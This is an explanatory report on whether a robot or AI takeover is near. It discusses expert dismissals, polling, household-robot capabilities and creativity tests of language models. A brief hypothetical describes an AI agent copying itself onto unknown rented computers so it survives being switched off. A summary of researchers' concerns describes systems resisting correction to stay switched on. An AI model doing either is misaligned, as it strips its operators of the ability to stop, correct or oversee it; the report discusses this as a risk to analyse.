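# Is a robot takeover near, and is long-run AI risk a serious question?

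## The usual dismissal and the two kinds of takeover

A robot takeover, or artificial intelligence (AI) takeover, is a hypothetical outcome in which machines gain the power over human affairs that people hold now. AI is the general name for computer programs that do things that otherwise take human intelligence, such as holding a conversation or planning a route. A robot is a machine with sensors and motors that acts on the physical world under a program's control. The word "robot" came into English from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rebel and bring about the extinction of humanity.

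Many people dismiss the idea of a robot takeover, usually arguing that machines have no creativity or feelings. Experts have published similar dismissals for more than a decade, though their reasons have varied more than their conclusions.

Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, contrasted the worries of Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk with the views of five academics and technologists who thought such worries overblown. He summarized their view as being that machines are too far behind in creativity, common sense and coping with change to replace people in the foreseeable future. This argument does not mention emotion. The closest the article comes is a remark by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, who called the prospect of "computers suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. Littman was more concerned about automated traders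 crashing the economy and power grids overreacting and shutting down.

Dileep George, an AI researcher who co-founded the company Vicarious, gave other reasons in January 2016, in the World Economic Forum's *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us*. He said the ability to "learn, imagine and reason like a human" was many years and many basic discoveries away, and he compared the behaviour of the Siri voice assistant and the self-driving cars of the day to that of reptiles. He also discussed the story of a robot that is asked to dry up a spill and keeps going until it has dried up the oceans. He argued that a machine clever enough to find a way to do that would almost certainly be clever enough to understand why it would be a problem.

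In April 2018, Krüger and Dolriis, two roboticists at the University of Southern Denmark, published *5 reasons robots aren't going to take over the world*. Four of their reasons were engineering problems, including the clumsiness of robot hands and the lack of any match for human skin. The fifth was that people might decide not to build such robots, or might regulate them. None of the five relied on creativity or emotion. Krüger and Dolriis predicted that robots would remain recognisable as machines for at least two decades.

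Anna Korhonen, professor of natural language processing at Cambridge, included both creativity and feeling in the case she made to Woodward in *This idea must die*, some time after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a language model, which engineers make by training a program on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then training it further to act as an assistant. Training automatically adjusts the program's internal numbers, over a great many examples, until its output scores better on some measure. The engineers choose the examples and the measure, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line.

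Korhonen thought that ChatGPT only repeats existing knowledge and cannot empathise, and that machines in general "still lack the world experience, creativity, empathy, values and social skills of humans". She saw no technical basis for talk of AI taking over, but declined to say "never". She called for urgent regulation because she thought inequality and threats to privacy and security were more pressing than a takeover.

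### The argument step by step

The version that people give in conversation is tidier than any of these. It runs as follows:

1. Machines lack creativity.
2. Machines lack emotion.
3. Taking over would need both creativity and emotion.
4. So machines will not take over soon.
5. So a takeover is not worth worrying about.

In this report, "near-term" means within about five years of late 2026, or until about the end of 2031. We give a date so that claims about "soon" can be checked. "Long-run" means any time after that, or a date nobody can specify.

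The argument contains two separate inferences. One is that machines will not take over soon because they lack creativity and emotion. Even if they do lack both today, the conclusion also needs a forecast of how long that will last. The experts did supply one. Korhonen expected the science to stay as it was "for a long time to come", and George's forecast rested on the discoveries still to be made. Such forecasts can be wrong even when the description of present machines is right. The inference also assumes that a takeover requires creativity and emotion. If it doesn't, even a permanent lack of both would give no reason to expect a takeover later rather than sooner.

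The other inference is that because a takeover will not happen soon, it is not worth worrying about. People do prepare for some distant events. A thirty-year-old may pay into a pension, and a city may build a flood barrier for a storm that engineers expect once in several centuries. The inference depends on a further assumption, that people will see the danger coming and have time to deal with it. Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of the machine-intelligence company Numenta and one of Sherman's five experts, made this assumption when he said "we can easily change direction should new existential threats appear". George made a similar one when he expected each step towards human-level AI to be a milestone that its makers would share and celebrate, so that progress would not stay hidden. These are claims about warning signs and how quickly institutions act, so no finding about creativity or emotion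 could settle them.

The views of two of the experts also fit poorly with the advice not to bother. Korhonen accepted that a takeover was far off but still wanted rules for AI at once, to address other harms. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research did not think people would lose control of AI, but his reason was that "we will be very proactive" in how they use it. His confidence therefore depends on somebody doing that work.

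### Takeover of daily life and loss of control

"Takeover" can mean two things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones. One is a takeover of daily life, in which robots or software do most of the work and make most of the decisions that people now handle at home, at work and in public. The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system that acts against their wishes.

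The first kind of takeover could happen without the second. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, pictures self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. If that came true, and the same thing happened in warehouses, kitchens and offices, machines would have taken over daily life and Theusch would be out of a job. But people would still control the trucks as long as the owners could halt them, change their instructions or scrap them, and a government could order the whole fleet off the road.

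A different kind of system, an AI agent, can illustrate loss of control without a takeover of daily life. An agent is a language model that has a task and tools, such as a web browser or the means to run other programs, and that takes many steps without a person approving each one. A goal, in this sense, is an outcome that a system's actions steer towards, with changes of course when something gets in the way. The word doesn't imply feeling, since a chess program has the goal of checkmate. A company might give an agent the goal of keeping a website online. The agent could then copy itself onto rented computers that its operators don't know about, and the copies would keep running after the operators switched off the original. The operators would have lost control of the system, but everyone else would still drive their own truck and cook their own dinner, and no robots would be involved.

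Loss of control comes in degrees. A stray program that engineers track down within a week is a nuisance or a criminal matter, while the alarming scenarios involve a system that nobody can stop. The two kinds of takeover are also related, because a society that had handed most of its work to software would have more to lose if people could no longer correct some of that software.

The experts' reasons bear on different kinds of takeover. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in a passage Sherman reproduced that the obstacles to replacing workers in tasks that need "adaptability, common sense, and creativity remain immense". Those obstacles and the clumsy hands that Krüger and Dolriis described are reasons to expect a slow takeover of daily life. They have little bearing on the imagined agent, which has no hands and doesn't replace workers. Hawkins and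 Horvitz were talking about loss of control, but they mostly offered confidence that people would respond in time.

### What the public thinks

Americans in 2026 lean towards worry about AI, though how far depends on the question. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June and asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. 52% said more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally both. The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by August 2023 and has barely moved since. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026 (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

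Pew's question is about daily life. The same survey also asked what AI will do to American jobs over the next 20 years, and 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Neither question is about loss of control, and a person could answer "more concerned" to the first while thinking only of chatbots in schools.

YouGov (2026) came closer to it by asking 1,099 adult citizens how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The survey ran from 31 March to 2 April and had a margin of error of 3.8 points. Of those surveyed, 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, while 22% were not very concerned, 16% were not concerned at all and 18% were not sure. In total, 45% had some concern and 38% had little or none. The end of the human race is only the worst thing that loss of control might lead to. In an earlier YouGov survey,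 from 18 February to 1 March, which asked about "a technology" without naming AI, 41% were very or somewhat concerned.

The spring survey also bears on the premises of the dismissal. When asked how much they trusted AI to "create original ideas", 52% of respondents answered "not much" or "not at all", and 38% answered a fair amount or a great deal. YouGov then asked people to compare AI with professionals at a range of tasks, now and in ten years. For stand-up comedy, 55% thought AI was worse than the professionals today, and 49% thought it would still be worse in ten years. For therapy, the figures were 55% and 50%. Slightly more than half of the public, then, holds something like the first two lines of the argument, and most of them expect little change by the mid-2030s. The totals don't show how many of these people also worry about the end of the human race.

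Later polls gave higher figures. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, added that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. The difference from YouGov's 45% might come from six months of news or from the different question, and we can't tell which from these two polls. In October the Los Angeles Times reported a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That question is the closest of all these to loss of control as defined above.

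However, people can worry about AI without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken from 29 May to 3 June for the magazine *The Argument*. Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. "Don't care" is probably too strong, since voters limited to two issues can leave out a third that they take seriously, and some may think that voting will not affect it. But the result shows that a person can reject the first four lines of the dismissal and, in practice, still act on the fifth.

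### The researchers who disagree

Some of the best-known researchers in the field take the opposite view. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind today's language models, and Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. They argue, in outline, that companies are on course to build systems that outdo people at pursuing goals, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure the goals are the ones people intended. A capable system with the wrong goal could then resist correction, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. They fear that people will lose control of such systems, which they think could happen without the machines hating anyone. Hinton told the BBC in 2023 that, as far as he could tell, AI systems were not yet more intelligent than people, but "I think they soon may be" (reported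 by the technology site TechPowerUp). All three want work on the problem to start before such systems exist.

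## What robots can and cannot yet do in homes, streets and factories

Most robots at work today repeat movements that engineers programmed for one job in one place. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, give the example of an arm that welds the same joint on car frames thousands of times. To take over daily life, robots would have to work without such preparation, because no two kitchens are alike and each one changes during the day. Several companies are building robots to do this, but they are still far from reliable enough for a household.

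### From an instruction to a movement

The newer robots run on a robot foundation model, a model trained on broad data to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Engineers train it much as they train a language model.

Suppose someone asks a household robot to put a mug in a basket. The robot's cameras take pictures of the room, and sensors in its joints measure the position of its limbs. A computer converts the pictures, the measurements and the request into numbers and feeds them to the model. The model outputs a short sequence of target positions for the joints, covering perhaps the next second or less, and the motors move towards them. The scene has then changed slightly, so the cameras take new pictures and the cycle starts again. If the mug slips, the next pictures show its new position, and a well-trained model outputs a movement towards it, even though nobody has written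 a rule for a mug that slips.

Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, divided this work between two networks. Figure's *Helix* describes a design in which both networks take in the same images. The slower network produces a list of numbers that represents the task. The faster one combines that list with fresh images and outputs new targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. It also estimates how much of the task is complete, which makes it easier to string several tasks together. The later version in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* also takes in touch and body position, and controls every motor in the robot. A third network beneath it keeps the robot's motion stable. Figure trained this third network on over 1,000 hours of human motion data and in simulation, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

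Training examples are harder to get for robots than for language models. Training a language model can start with text that people have already put on the internet, which is in the same form as the model's output. No comparable collection of movements exists for robots. Videos of people doing housework are plentiful, but they don't record how hard the fingers press, when a wet plate starts to slide, or how much a tight lid resists. A person's hand also differs from a robot's in shape and joints, so the videos don't provide the commands the robot's motors need.

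Engineers generally have to run a machine fitted with sensors to record touch and force. They commonly use teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot from a distance while a computer logs the commands and sensor readings. Each hour of recordings takes at least an hour of a person's time, and readings from one robot's fingertips may be little use for a hand with different sensors. BEHAVIOR, a Stanford project that tests household robots in simulation, bought over 1,200 hours of demonstrations made by people steering simulated robots, and described that scale as rare in the field.

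Figure has tried to get round the shortage by paying people for video of everyday work, because it thinks getting robots to cope with new places "is a data problem". According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, contributors have uploaded more than 16 million videos to its Index dataset, and 30 minutes of new video arrive every second. At that rate Index takes in 1,200 hours of video in 40 minutes, but an hour of it isn't equivalent to an hour of the BEHAVIOR recordings, which include the commands that moved the robot.

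Because of this, developers usually train a model in two stages. They pretrain it on broad data, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of one chore. Rivière and Denain describe a test of this approach by the Toyota Research Institute, which compared one pretrained model, after fine-tuning, with specialist models each trained on a single task. Across 1,800 trials with real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the pretrained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly every task.

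### Epoch's review of fourteen tasks

Rivière and Denain published their review in February 2026 for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They chose fourteen tasks and judged the best robot they could find for each, whatever its shape. They left out robots that follow a script or that a person steers. They then assigned each task one of five levels of readiness.

| Level | What it means | Tasks at this level |
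|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals; assembling flat-pack furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash; watering plants; connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects such as keys |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required skills work fairly reliably in controlled places | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom; sorting packages |
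| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role | Delivering food; transporting a person inside a building |
| Production deployment | Businesses use the robots and gain from them | Picking and placing warehouse items; underwater inspection |

Warehouse picking was the only task at the top level that involved handling objects. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm, moves goods in and out of storage compartments at close to human speed, and adjusts its grip for items as different as a book and a bag of sweets. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put the reliability of such systems above 99%. But Amazon designed the surroundings to suit the machine. Vulcan works in an area without people, barely moves from its spot, and alerts a person when it can't handle an item.

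Among household chores, laundry and tidying were closest to real use. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds robot foundation models, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. One of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home that was new to it. A DYNA Robotics robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. However, towels are simpler and more uniform than a family's laundry.

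No robot could clean a whole kitchen. Figure's robot could load a dishwasher, add detergent and start the cycle, but it loaded only larger items, not forks and knives. Cooking was further off. Robots had grilled meat and made a peanut butter sandwich, but none except specialised kitchen machines had made pasta or a salad. In the most capable demonstrations, people had peeled and cut the ingredients beforehand.

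Delivery robots, by contrast, had paying customers. Wheeled robots were carrying Uber Eats orders in parts of Japan, and drones were delivering in a few American cities. Both operated only in small zones, and the wheeled robots occasionally got stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

Rivière and Denain say robots are better at navigation than at handling objects mainly because navigation tolerates larger errors. A robot can stray 10 cm while crossing a room and still reach the other side, but if its hand is 10 cm off, it misses the glass. Handling also requires the robot to grip the glass firmly enough to hold it without breaking it, whereas a delivery robot should ideally touch nothing on its way. And skills learned in simulation transfer to the real world more reliably for moving around than for handling objects.

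The main bottleneck, in their view, is transfer, a robot's ability to do a learned task in a place or with objects it was not trained on. Most demonstrations showed a robot doing a task in the setting where it had learned it. *π0.5* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, also calls this kind of generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility. Factory robots can manage with little transfer because factory owners control the surroundings, but a home robot has to handle new household objects without being retrained.

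The robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but their speed mattered less because a robot can spend all afternoon on the laundry while its owner is out.

Much of the evidence came from companies' own demonstrations, and Rivière and Denain assumed that a robot could not repeat a task in a new setting unless someone had shown it doing so. Figure's earlier tidying demonstration, for example, gave no evidence that the robot could tidy another room.

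### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure took up that problem seven months later. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that its robots were working in them "without any new training". A new model, Helix 2.5, controlled a humanoid robot as it picked up toys in a living room, folded towels and made a bed. Figure had fine-tuned the model for each of these chores beforehand, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new.

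Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) sets out the rules Figure fixed before the trials. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most a minute for each toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel so that the four corners lay within about an inch of one another. On the bed, the pillows and both corners of the duvet had to reach the top third, and the cover had to be smooth. A trial counted as a failure if the chore was left partly undone or a person stepped in for safety. Figure used a single fixed version of the model for each chore in all 30 homes.

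The robot completed the whole chore in 56% of trials. Figure also trained a second model with the same design, training method and examples of the three chores, but without pretraining on Index. It succeeded in 9% of trials. Леви reports in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*) that the first model succeeded in 237 of 420 trials and the second in 8.3%. The 56% combines all three chores, so the robot may have been good with towels and poor with beds, or the reverse.

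The two models differed only in pretraining, so the comparison is good evidence that the video of people helped. The gap would be smaller than sixfold against a stronger model, though. The weaker model started from random numbers, while Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a model already trained on other data to relate images and words. Figure also made a more demanding comparison, with a version of Helix 02 that had learned one of these chores in the same place where it was tested. Helix 2.5 matched its success rate in homes it had never been in, with half as many examples of the chore.

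In a separate experiment, Figure trained four models on increasingly large portions of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest. The models' error in predicting the right movement fell so steadily as the data grew that the company could forecast the result of the largest run from the smaller ones. If that pattern holds, more video should keep helping. But the experiment measured prediction error, and it isn't known how many more beds a robot would make for a given fall in that error.

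All of these results come from Figure, which chose the chores, rented the homes and reported the scores. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* pointed out that nobody outside the company has peer-reviewed them. Fortune (2025) had already questioned Figure's account of its work for the carmaker BMW, which is some reason for caution about this company in particular. However, Figure counted partial success as failure and published a success rate not far above half, which a company wouldn't do if it only wanted to impress.

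Figure also released about four hours of video. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), found that the robot folded towels almost without mistakes but slowly, taking more than five minutes for four. In another clip, the robot missed its first grab at the last object on the floor, then shifted its angle and tried again.

### A benchmark that runs in simulation

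A much lower number has circulated more widely. *Technical Performance* (2026), part of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), put robots' success at "only 12% of real household tasks". The exact figure is 12.4%, the best team's result on a benchmark called BEHAVIOR-1K, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*.

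BEHAVIOR-1K consists of 1,000 everyday chores, realistic in length and detail, that simulated robots attempt in simulated houses, gardens, restaurants and offices. Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics* (2025) describes 50 such environments, with more than 10,000 objects that follow realistic physics.

The 12.4% comes from a contest in late 2025 that used 50 of the 1,000 chores. Robot Learning Collective, an independent team, won it, a point ahead of a team from Nvidia's research division. The fifth-placed team scored 5.2%. The winners almost solved some chores and failed others in all ten trials. They reached 26% on a second score, which BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* explains as the share of a chore's sub-goals that the robot achieves. Their robot often got part of the way through a chore and then stopped or went wrong.

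BEHAVIOR and RLBench, an older test with a success rate of 89.4%, both run in simulation. The AI Index was therefore wrong to treat the gap between that rate and the 12% as showing how much harder unpredictable homes are than controlled laboratories. A likelier explanation is that RLBench's tasks are short and done by a robot arm at a table, while BEHAVIOR's chores have many steps and take the robot from room to room.

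The gap between 12.4% and Figure's 56% also doesn't measure nine months of progress, because the tests differed. Figure's robot worked in real homes, which is harder in some ways, but it had only three chores to do, with a version of the model tuned for each, while the contest covered fifty. The contest's second edition may give a fairer measure of change. BEHAVIOR (2026) has doubled the number of chores to 100 and plans to announce the winners on 4 November 2026.

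### Why small errors ruin long chores

Suppose a robot must get all ten steps of a chore right, and its success at one step has no effect on the others. If its chance of success at each step is *p*, its chance of finishing the chore is *p*¹⁰. At 95% per step, it finishes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). At 99% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. The difference between 95% and 99% would be hard to spot in a video of a single grasp, but it cuts failed chores from about four in ten to one in ten.

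The same calculation also works in reverse. If a robot clears 15 toys from a floor 56% of the time, with equal odds for each toy, it must succeed with each toy about 96% of the time. To clear the floor 99 times in 100, it could fail with only about one toy in 1,500. Figure didn't report a separate score for toys, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest why the last stage of making a robot dependable may take longer than the first.

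Households also want more than one chore done. If a robot picks up the toys, folds the towels and makes the bed with an independent 56% chance of success at each, it will complete all three on about 18% of days (0.56³ ≈ 0.18).

Real failures aren't completely independent. A dim, cluttered house may make every chore harder, so successes cluster in the easier houses and the robot completes all three chores somewhat more often than 18% of the time. Recovering from failures can make a bigger difference. If the robot that gets 95% of steps right detects each failure and can retry once at the same odds, it fails only one step in 400 and completes the ten-step chore about 97.5% of the time instead of 60%.

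That is why the second grab in Figure's video matters more than it might seem. But a second try helps only when the first failure does no lasting harm. A robot can try again after dropping a toy on the carpet, but not after breaking a glass. Rivière and Denain give this as one reason cooking is so hard for robots, since a robot can't undo leaving a pan on the heat too long.

### Robots at work in late 2026

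The International Federation of Robotics reported in September 2026 that factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before, and installed over 600,000 that year. Shipments of professional service robots, which do jobs such as moving goods or cleaning for businesses, rose 24% to almost 250,000, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Very few of the 5 million factory robots resemble those in Figure's test, since the large majority follow scripts or a human operator's commands.

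Humanoid robots have done some factory work. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* passes on BMW's own account of a ten-month pilot at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. An earlier Figure robot picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding, moving more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or a little over one a minute. The work was useful, but the robot did only one job, and BMW put up extra safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's wireless network for the trial.

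Self-driving taxis have got much further. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was providing about 450,000 trips a week across five American cities, according to the AI Index, and Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, completed 11 million driverless rides in 2025, up 175% in a year. The services operate mostly where the weather is good, and remote staff can take over when a car needs help. Even so, members of the public now routinely trust these cars with their lives in ordinary traffic. The taxis' progress supports Rivière and Denain's point about navigation, since a car has to get through the street without touching anything.

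Few home robots are on sale beyond vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. The company 1X is taking orders for a humanoid called NEO, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and says US deliveries will start in 2026. According to Market Business News, 1X promises only "basic autonomy" at first. Owners will be able to book a remote expert to supervise the robot during unfamiliar or complicated jobs, so a stranger may see inside their homes through its cameras. 1X has shown NEO watering plants, but Rivière and Denain didn't think the robot was acting on its own.

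Remote help makes deployment figures harder to interpret. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but that many unusual situations required teleoperation. A robot that a person steers through the difficult parts can still be worth buying, but it doesn't replace the cleaner's judgement, and some of the work moves to a remote operator. A count of robots sold doesn't show this, so judging how far robots have taken over also requires knowing how many hours they work without help.

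### Two forecasts for humanoid robots

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in March 2025 that the wide use of humanoid robots in factories was less than five years away. He expected factories to adopt them first because factory tasks are specific and the surroundings are controlled. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks that humanoids with useful hands are more than ten years away. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia makes the chips that robot companies train their models on, and Brooks later co-founded a company whose warehouse robots run on wheels.

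Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argued that human skill with the hands depends on thousands of touch sensors in the skin, and that companies were trying to teach robots this skill from video, which leaves touch out. Krüger and Dolriis had pointed to the same gap in 2018. Brooks also warned that a full-sized humanoid puts a great deal of energy into staying upright and can hurt anyone nearby when it falls.

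Figure's September result counts against the strongest version of Brooks's argument, because a model pretrained on video of people did far better than one without it. But handling toys, towels and duvets doesn't require much control of force, and a clumsy grip doesn't damage them. Where touch matters more, the evidence from Rivière and Denain's review supports Brooks. Physical Intelligence's robot could turn a key in a lock, about five times slower than a person, but nobody had shown it managing a different lock. Its success rate across a set of similarly difficult tasks averaged about 52%. Figure's decision to put touch sensors in its latest robot's hands also supports Brooks's argument.

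The two forecasts are also compatible, because Huang predicted how widely factories would use humanoids and Brooks predicted how skilful their hands would be. Carmakers could buy thousands of humanoids by 2030 to lift sheet metal, and the machines might still be unable to button a child's coat. The BMW pilot, with one robot working behind barriers, is only a small step towards the wide use that Huang expects.

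### How near a takeover of daily life by robots is

Robots alone are very unlikely to take over daily life before the end of 2031, partly because there would be too few of them. If the stock of industrial robots kept growing at 9% a year, factories would have about 8.4 million in 2031, compared with more than three billion workers worldwide. Annual shipments of professional service robots, growing at 24%, would reach about 900,000. Growth could be much faster if household robots became reliable, but companies would still have to build, sell and repair hundreds of millions of them, however good the software became.

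The change will probably be uneven. Machines could take over driving in many cities within those five years, because robotaxis already work and their numbers are rising fast. Warehouse work may follow. To clean up after dinner in any home without a person on call, a robot would have to be more reliable and better at applying its skills in unfamiliar homes than any company has yet demonstrated, and cooking dinner is harder still.

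People who dismiss a robot takeover are probably right about household robots in the near term, mainly because these robots still lack enough data, a good enough sense of touch and reliability. The usual reasons, that robots lack creativity or feelings, have little to do with it. A robot fails to make a bed because its hand loses the corner of the duvet, and creativity or feelings would not help it keep hold. Engineers are working on all three problems, and Figure's test suggests that the shortage of data may be easing. These problems also affect only machines that handle physical things, and much of people's paid work is done on a computer.

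## Whether machines lack creativity, and whether a takeover would need it

The claim that machines cannot create anything is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She suggested that the engine might even compose elaborate music if somebody could express the rules of harmony in a form it could process. But in her view, anything original in the music would come from whoever supplied the rules.

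In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out much of the theory behind computers, answered the objection that machines never do anything new. He argued that people can't be certain that they do either, because a person's original work may only have grown from what they were taught. He also rejected the claim that machines never surprise anyone, saying that they often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. This second reply is weak, since a surprise may show only that the observer was careless. But Turing also proposed building machines that learn, and he expected their teachers to know little of what went on inside them. Language models are machines of this kind. Nobody writes their behaviour line by line, so their output isn't limited to what engineers know how to specify.

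In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She separated ideas that are new only to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before, and she described three ways of arriving at a creative idea. Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system. Exploring means working within an accepted style or set of rules to find out what it allows, as a composer does when writing a new fugue. Transforming changes the rules so that people can have ideas the old rules excluded. One of Boden's examples was August Kekulé, who proposed in 1865 that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, when chemists thought of such molecules as open chains.

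Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed research up to June 2026 and judged that language models' creativity is mostly combinational, with limited exploration and hardly any evidence of transformation. Most of the experiments behind that judgement measure something narrower than any of Boden's three kinds of creativity.

### How psychologists test creativity

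Most creativity tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied and unusual ideas from one prompt. The Alternative Uses Task asks people to list as many new uses for a common object as they can. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gives the example of a brick, for which building a house is a typical answer and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one. Raters count the answers and the categories they fall into, and judge how detailed and original they are. Rating is slow and depends partly on the raters' taste.

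A newer test, the Divergent Association Task, needs no raters. It asks for ten words that differ from one another as much as possible in meaning and use. The version in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) allows only single English nouns, without proper names or technical terms. A program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects which other words tend to occur near it in a large collection of text. "Cat" and "dog" turn up in similar company, so their vectors point in similar directions. *Probing the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formula for the score:

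DAT = 100 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ))

Here n is the number of words, vᵢ and vⱼ are the vectors of two different words, and the sum runs over all such pairs in both orders. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is the average distance between the words, multiplied by 100. If every pair had a cosine of 0.2, the list would score 80.

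This formula doesn't measure usefulness, although psychologists usually define a creative idea as both new and useful. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) raises this objection and compares models with a program that draws words at random from a dictionary database. Words drawn at random can be far apart in meaning without any idea behind them.

People who score high on the word task also tend to do well at the Alternative Uses Task and at insight problems, so the word task is a reasonable shortcut for measuring creativity in people. That link may not hold for language models, because they learn in training which words tend to occur together, and the scoring program relies on much the same information.

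### Comparisons with people

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. It compared word lists from 100,000 people with 500 lists from each of a range of models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several leading models scored above the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than any model.

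The average of a group's top half is roughly the score that beats three-quarters of the group, so a model can fall below that average and still outscore most people. The researchers also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at higher temperatures, which make a model's choice of words more random. At the highest setting, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, which was above 72% of the human scores.

The models' lists scored lower when the researchers asked for any ten words, so the models were responding to the instructions. They did less well at writing. GPT-4's haikus and film synopses ranged more widely in meaning than its predecessor's, but less widely than people's.

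Qiu and Hu (2025), in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, gave models a starting word, asked for chains of 20 associated words, and measured how far apart the words in each chain were. A group of leading models scored about as well as a representative sample of American adults, and professional actors scored higher than both. The models produced fewer very good chains than people did, but no really poor ones. The best scores were close, at 0.850 for people and 0.825 for models, while the lowest were 0.346 for people and 0.689 for models.

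Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, asked 24 students and 24 language models to invent words and metaphors, such as "fur missiles" for angry small dogs. The models scored slightly higher, averaging 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the students averaged 0.48. This is weak evidence because none of the students was a native speaker of English, the language of the test, and the program that scored the answers used GPT-4. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* that language models acting as judges tend to favour text that models wrote.

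Other comparisons have given conflicting results. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, collected eight of them, including these five:

| People | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 42 psychology students | GPT-3 | People more original; the model's ideas more useful |
| 20 psychology students, in pairs | 10 chatbots | People more original; the chatbots' ideas more detailed |
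| 100 paid participants | 6 chatbots | No difference on average; 9% of people beat the chatbots |
| 256 paid participants | 3 chatbots | Chatbots ahead on average; the best people level or ahead |
| 151 paid participants | GPT-4 | The model more original |

Domanti and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in procedure, in people's ability and motivation, and in the models, which have improved. A participant who earns a fixed fee may stop after a few decent ideas, while a model continues for as long as the researcher asks. The number of answers matters a lot because someone who gives fifty is more likely to include an unusual one. Huang and colleagues report that the models' advantage was moderate in a study that set their number of answers in advance to match the people's. It was several times larger in a study that let the model answer at length and sampled from its answers afterwards,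 though the two studies also differed in task and scoring. Huang and colleagues also warn that the classic tests are decades old and that sample answers may have been in the models' training data, so they treat scores on such tests as upper limits.

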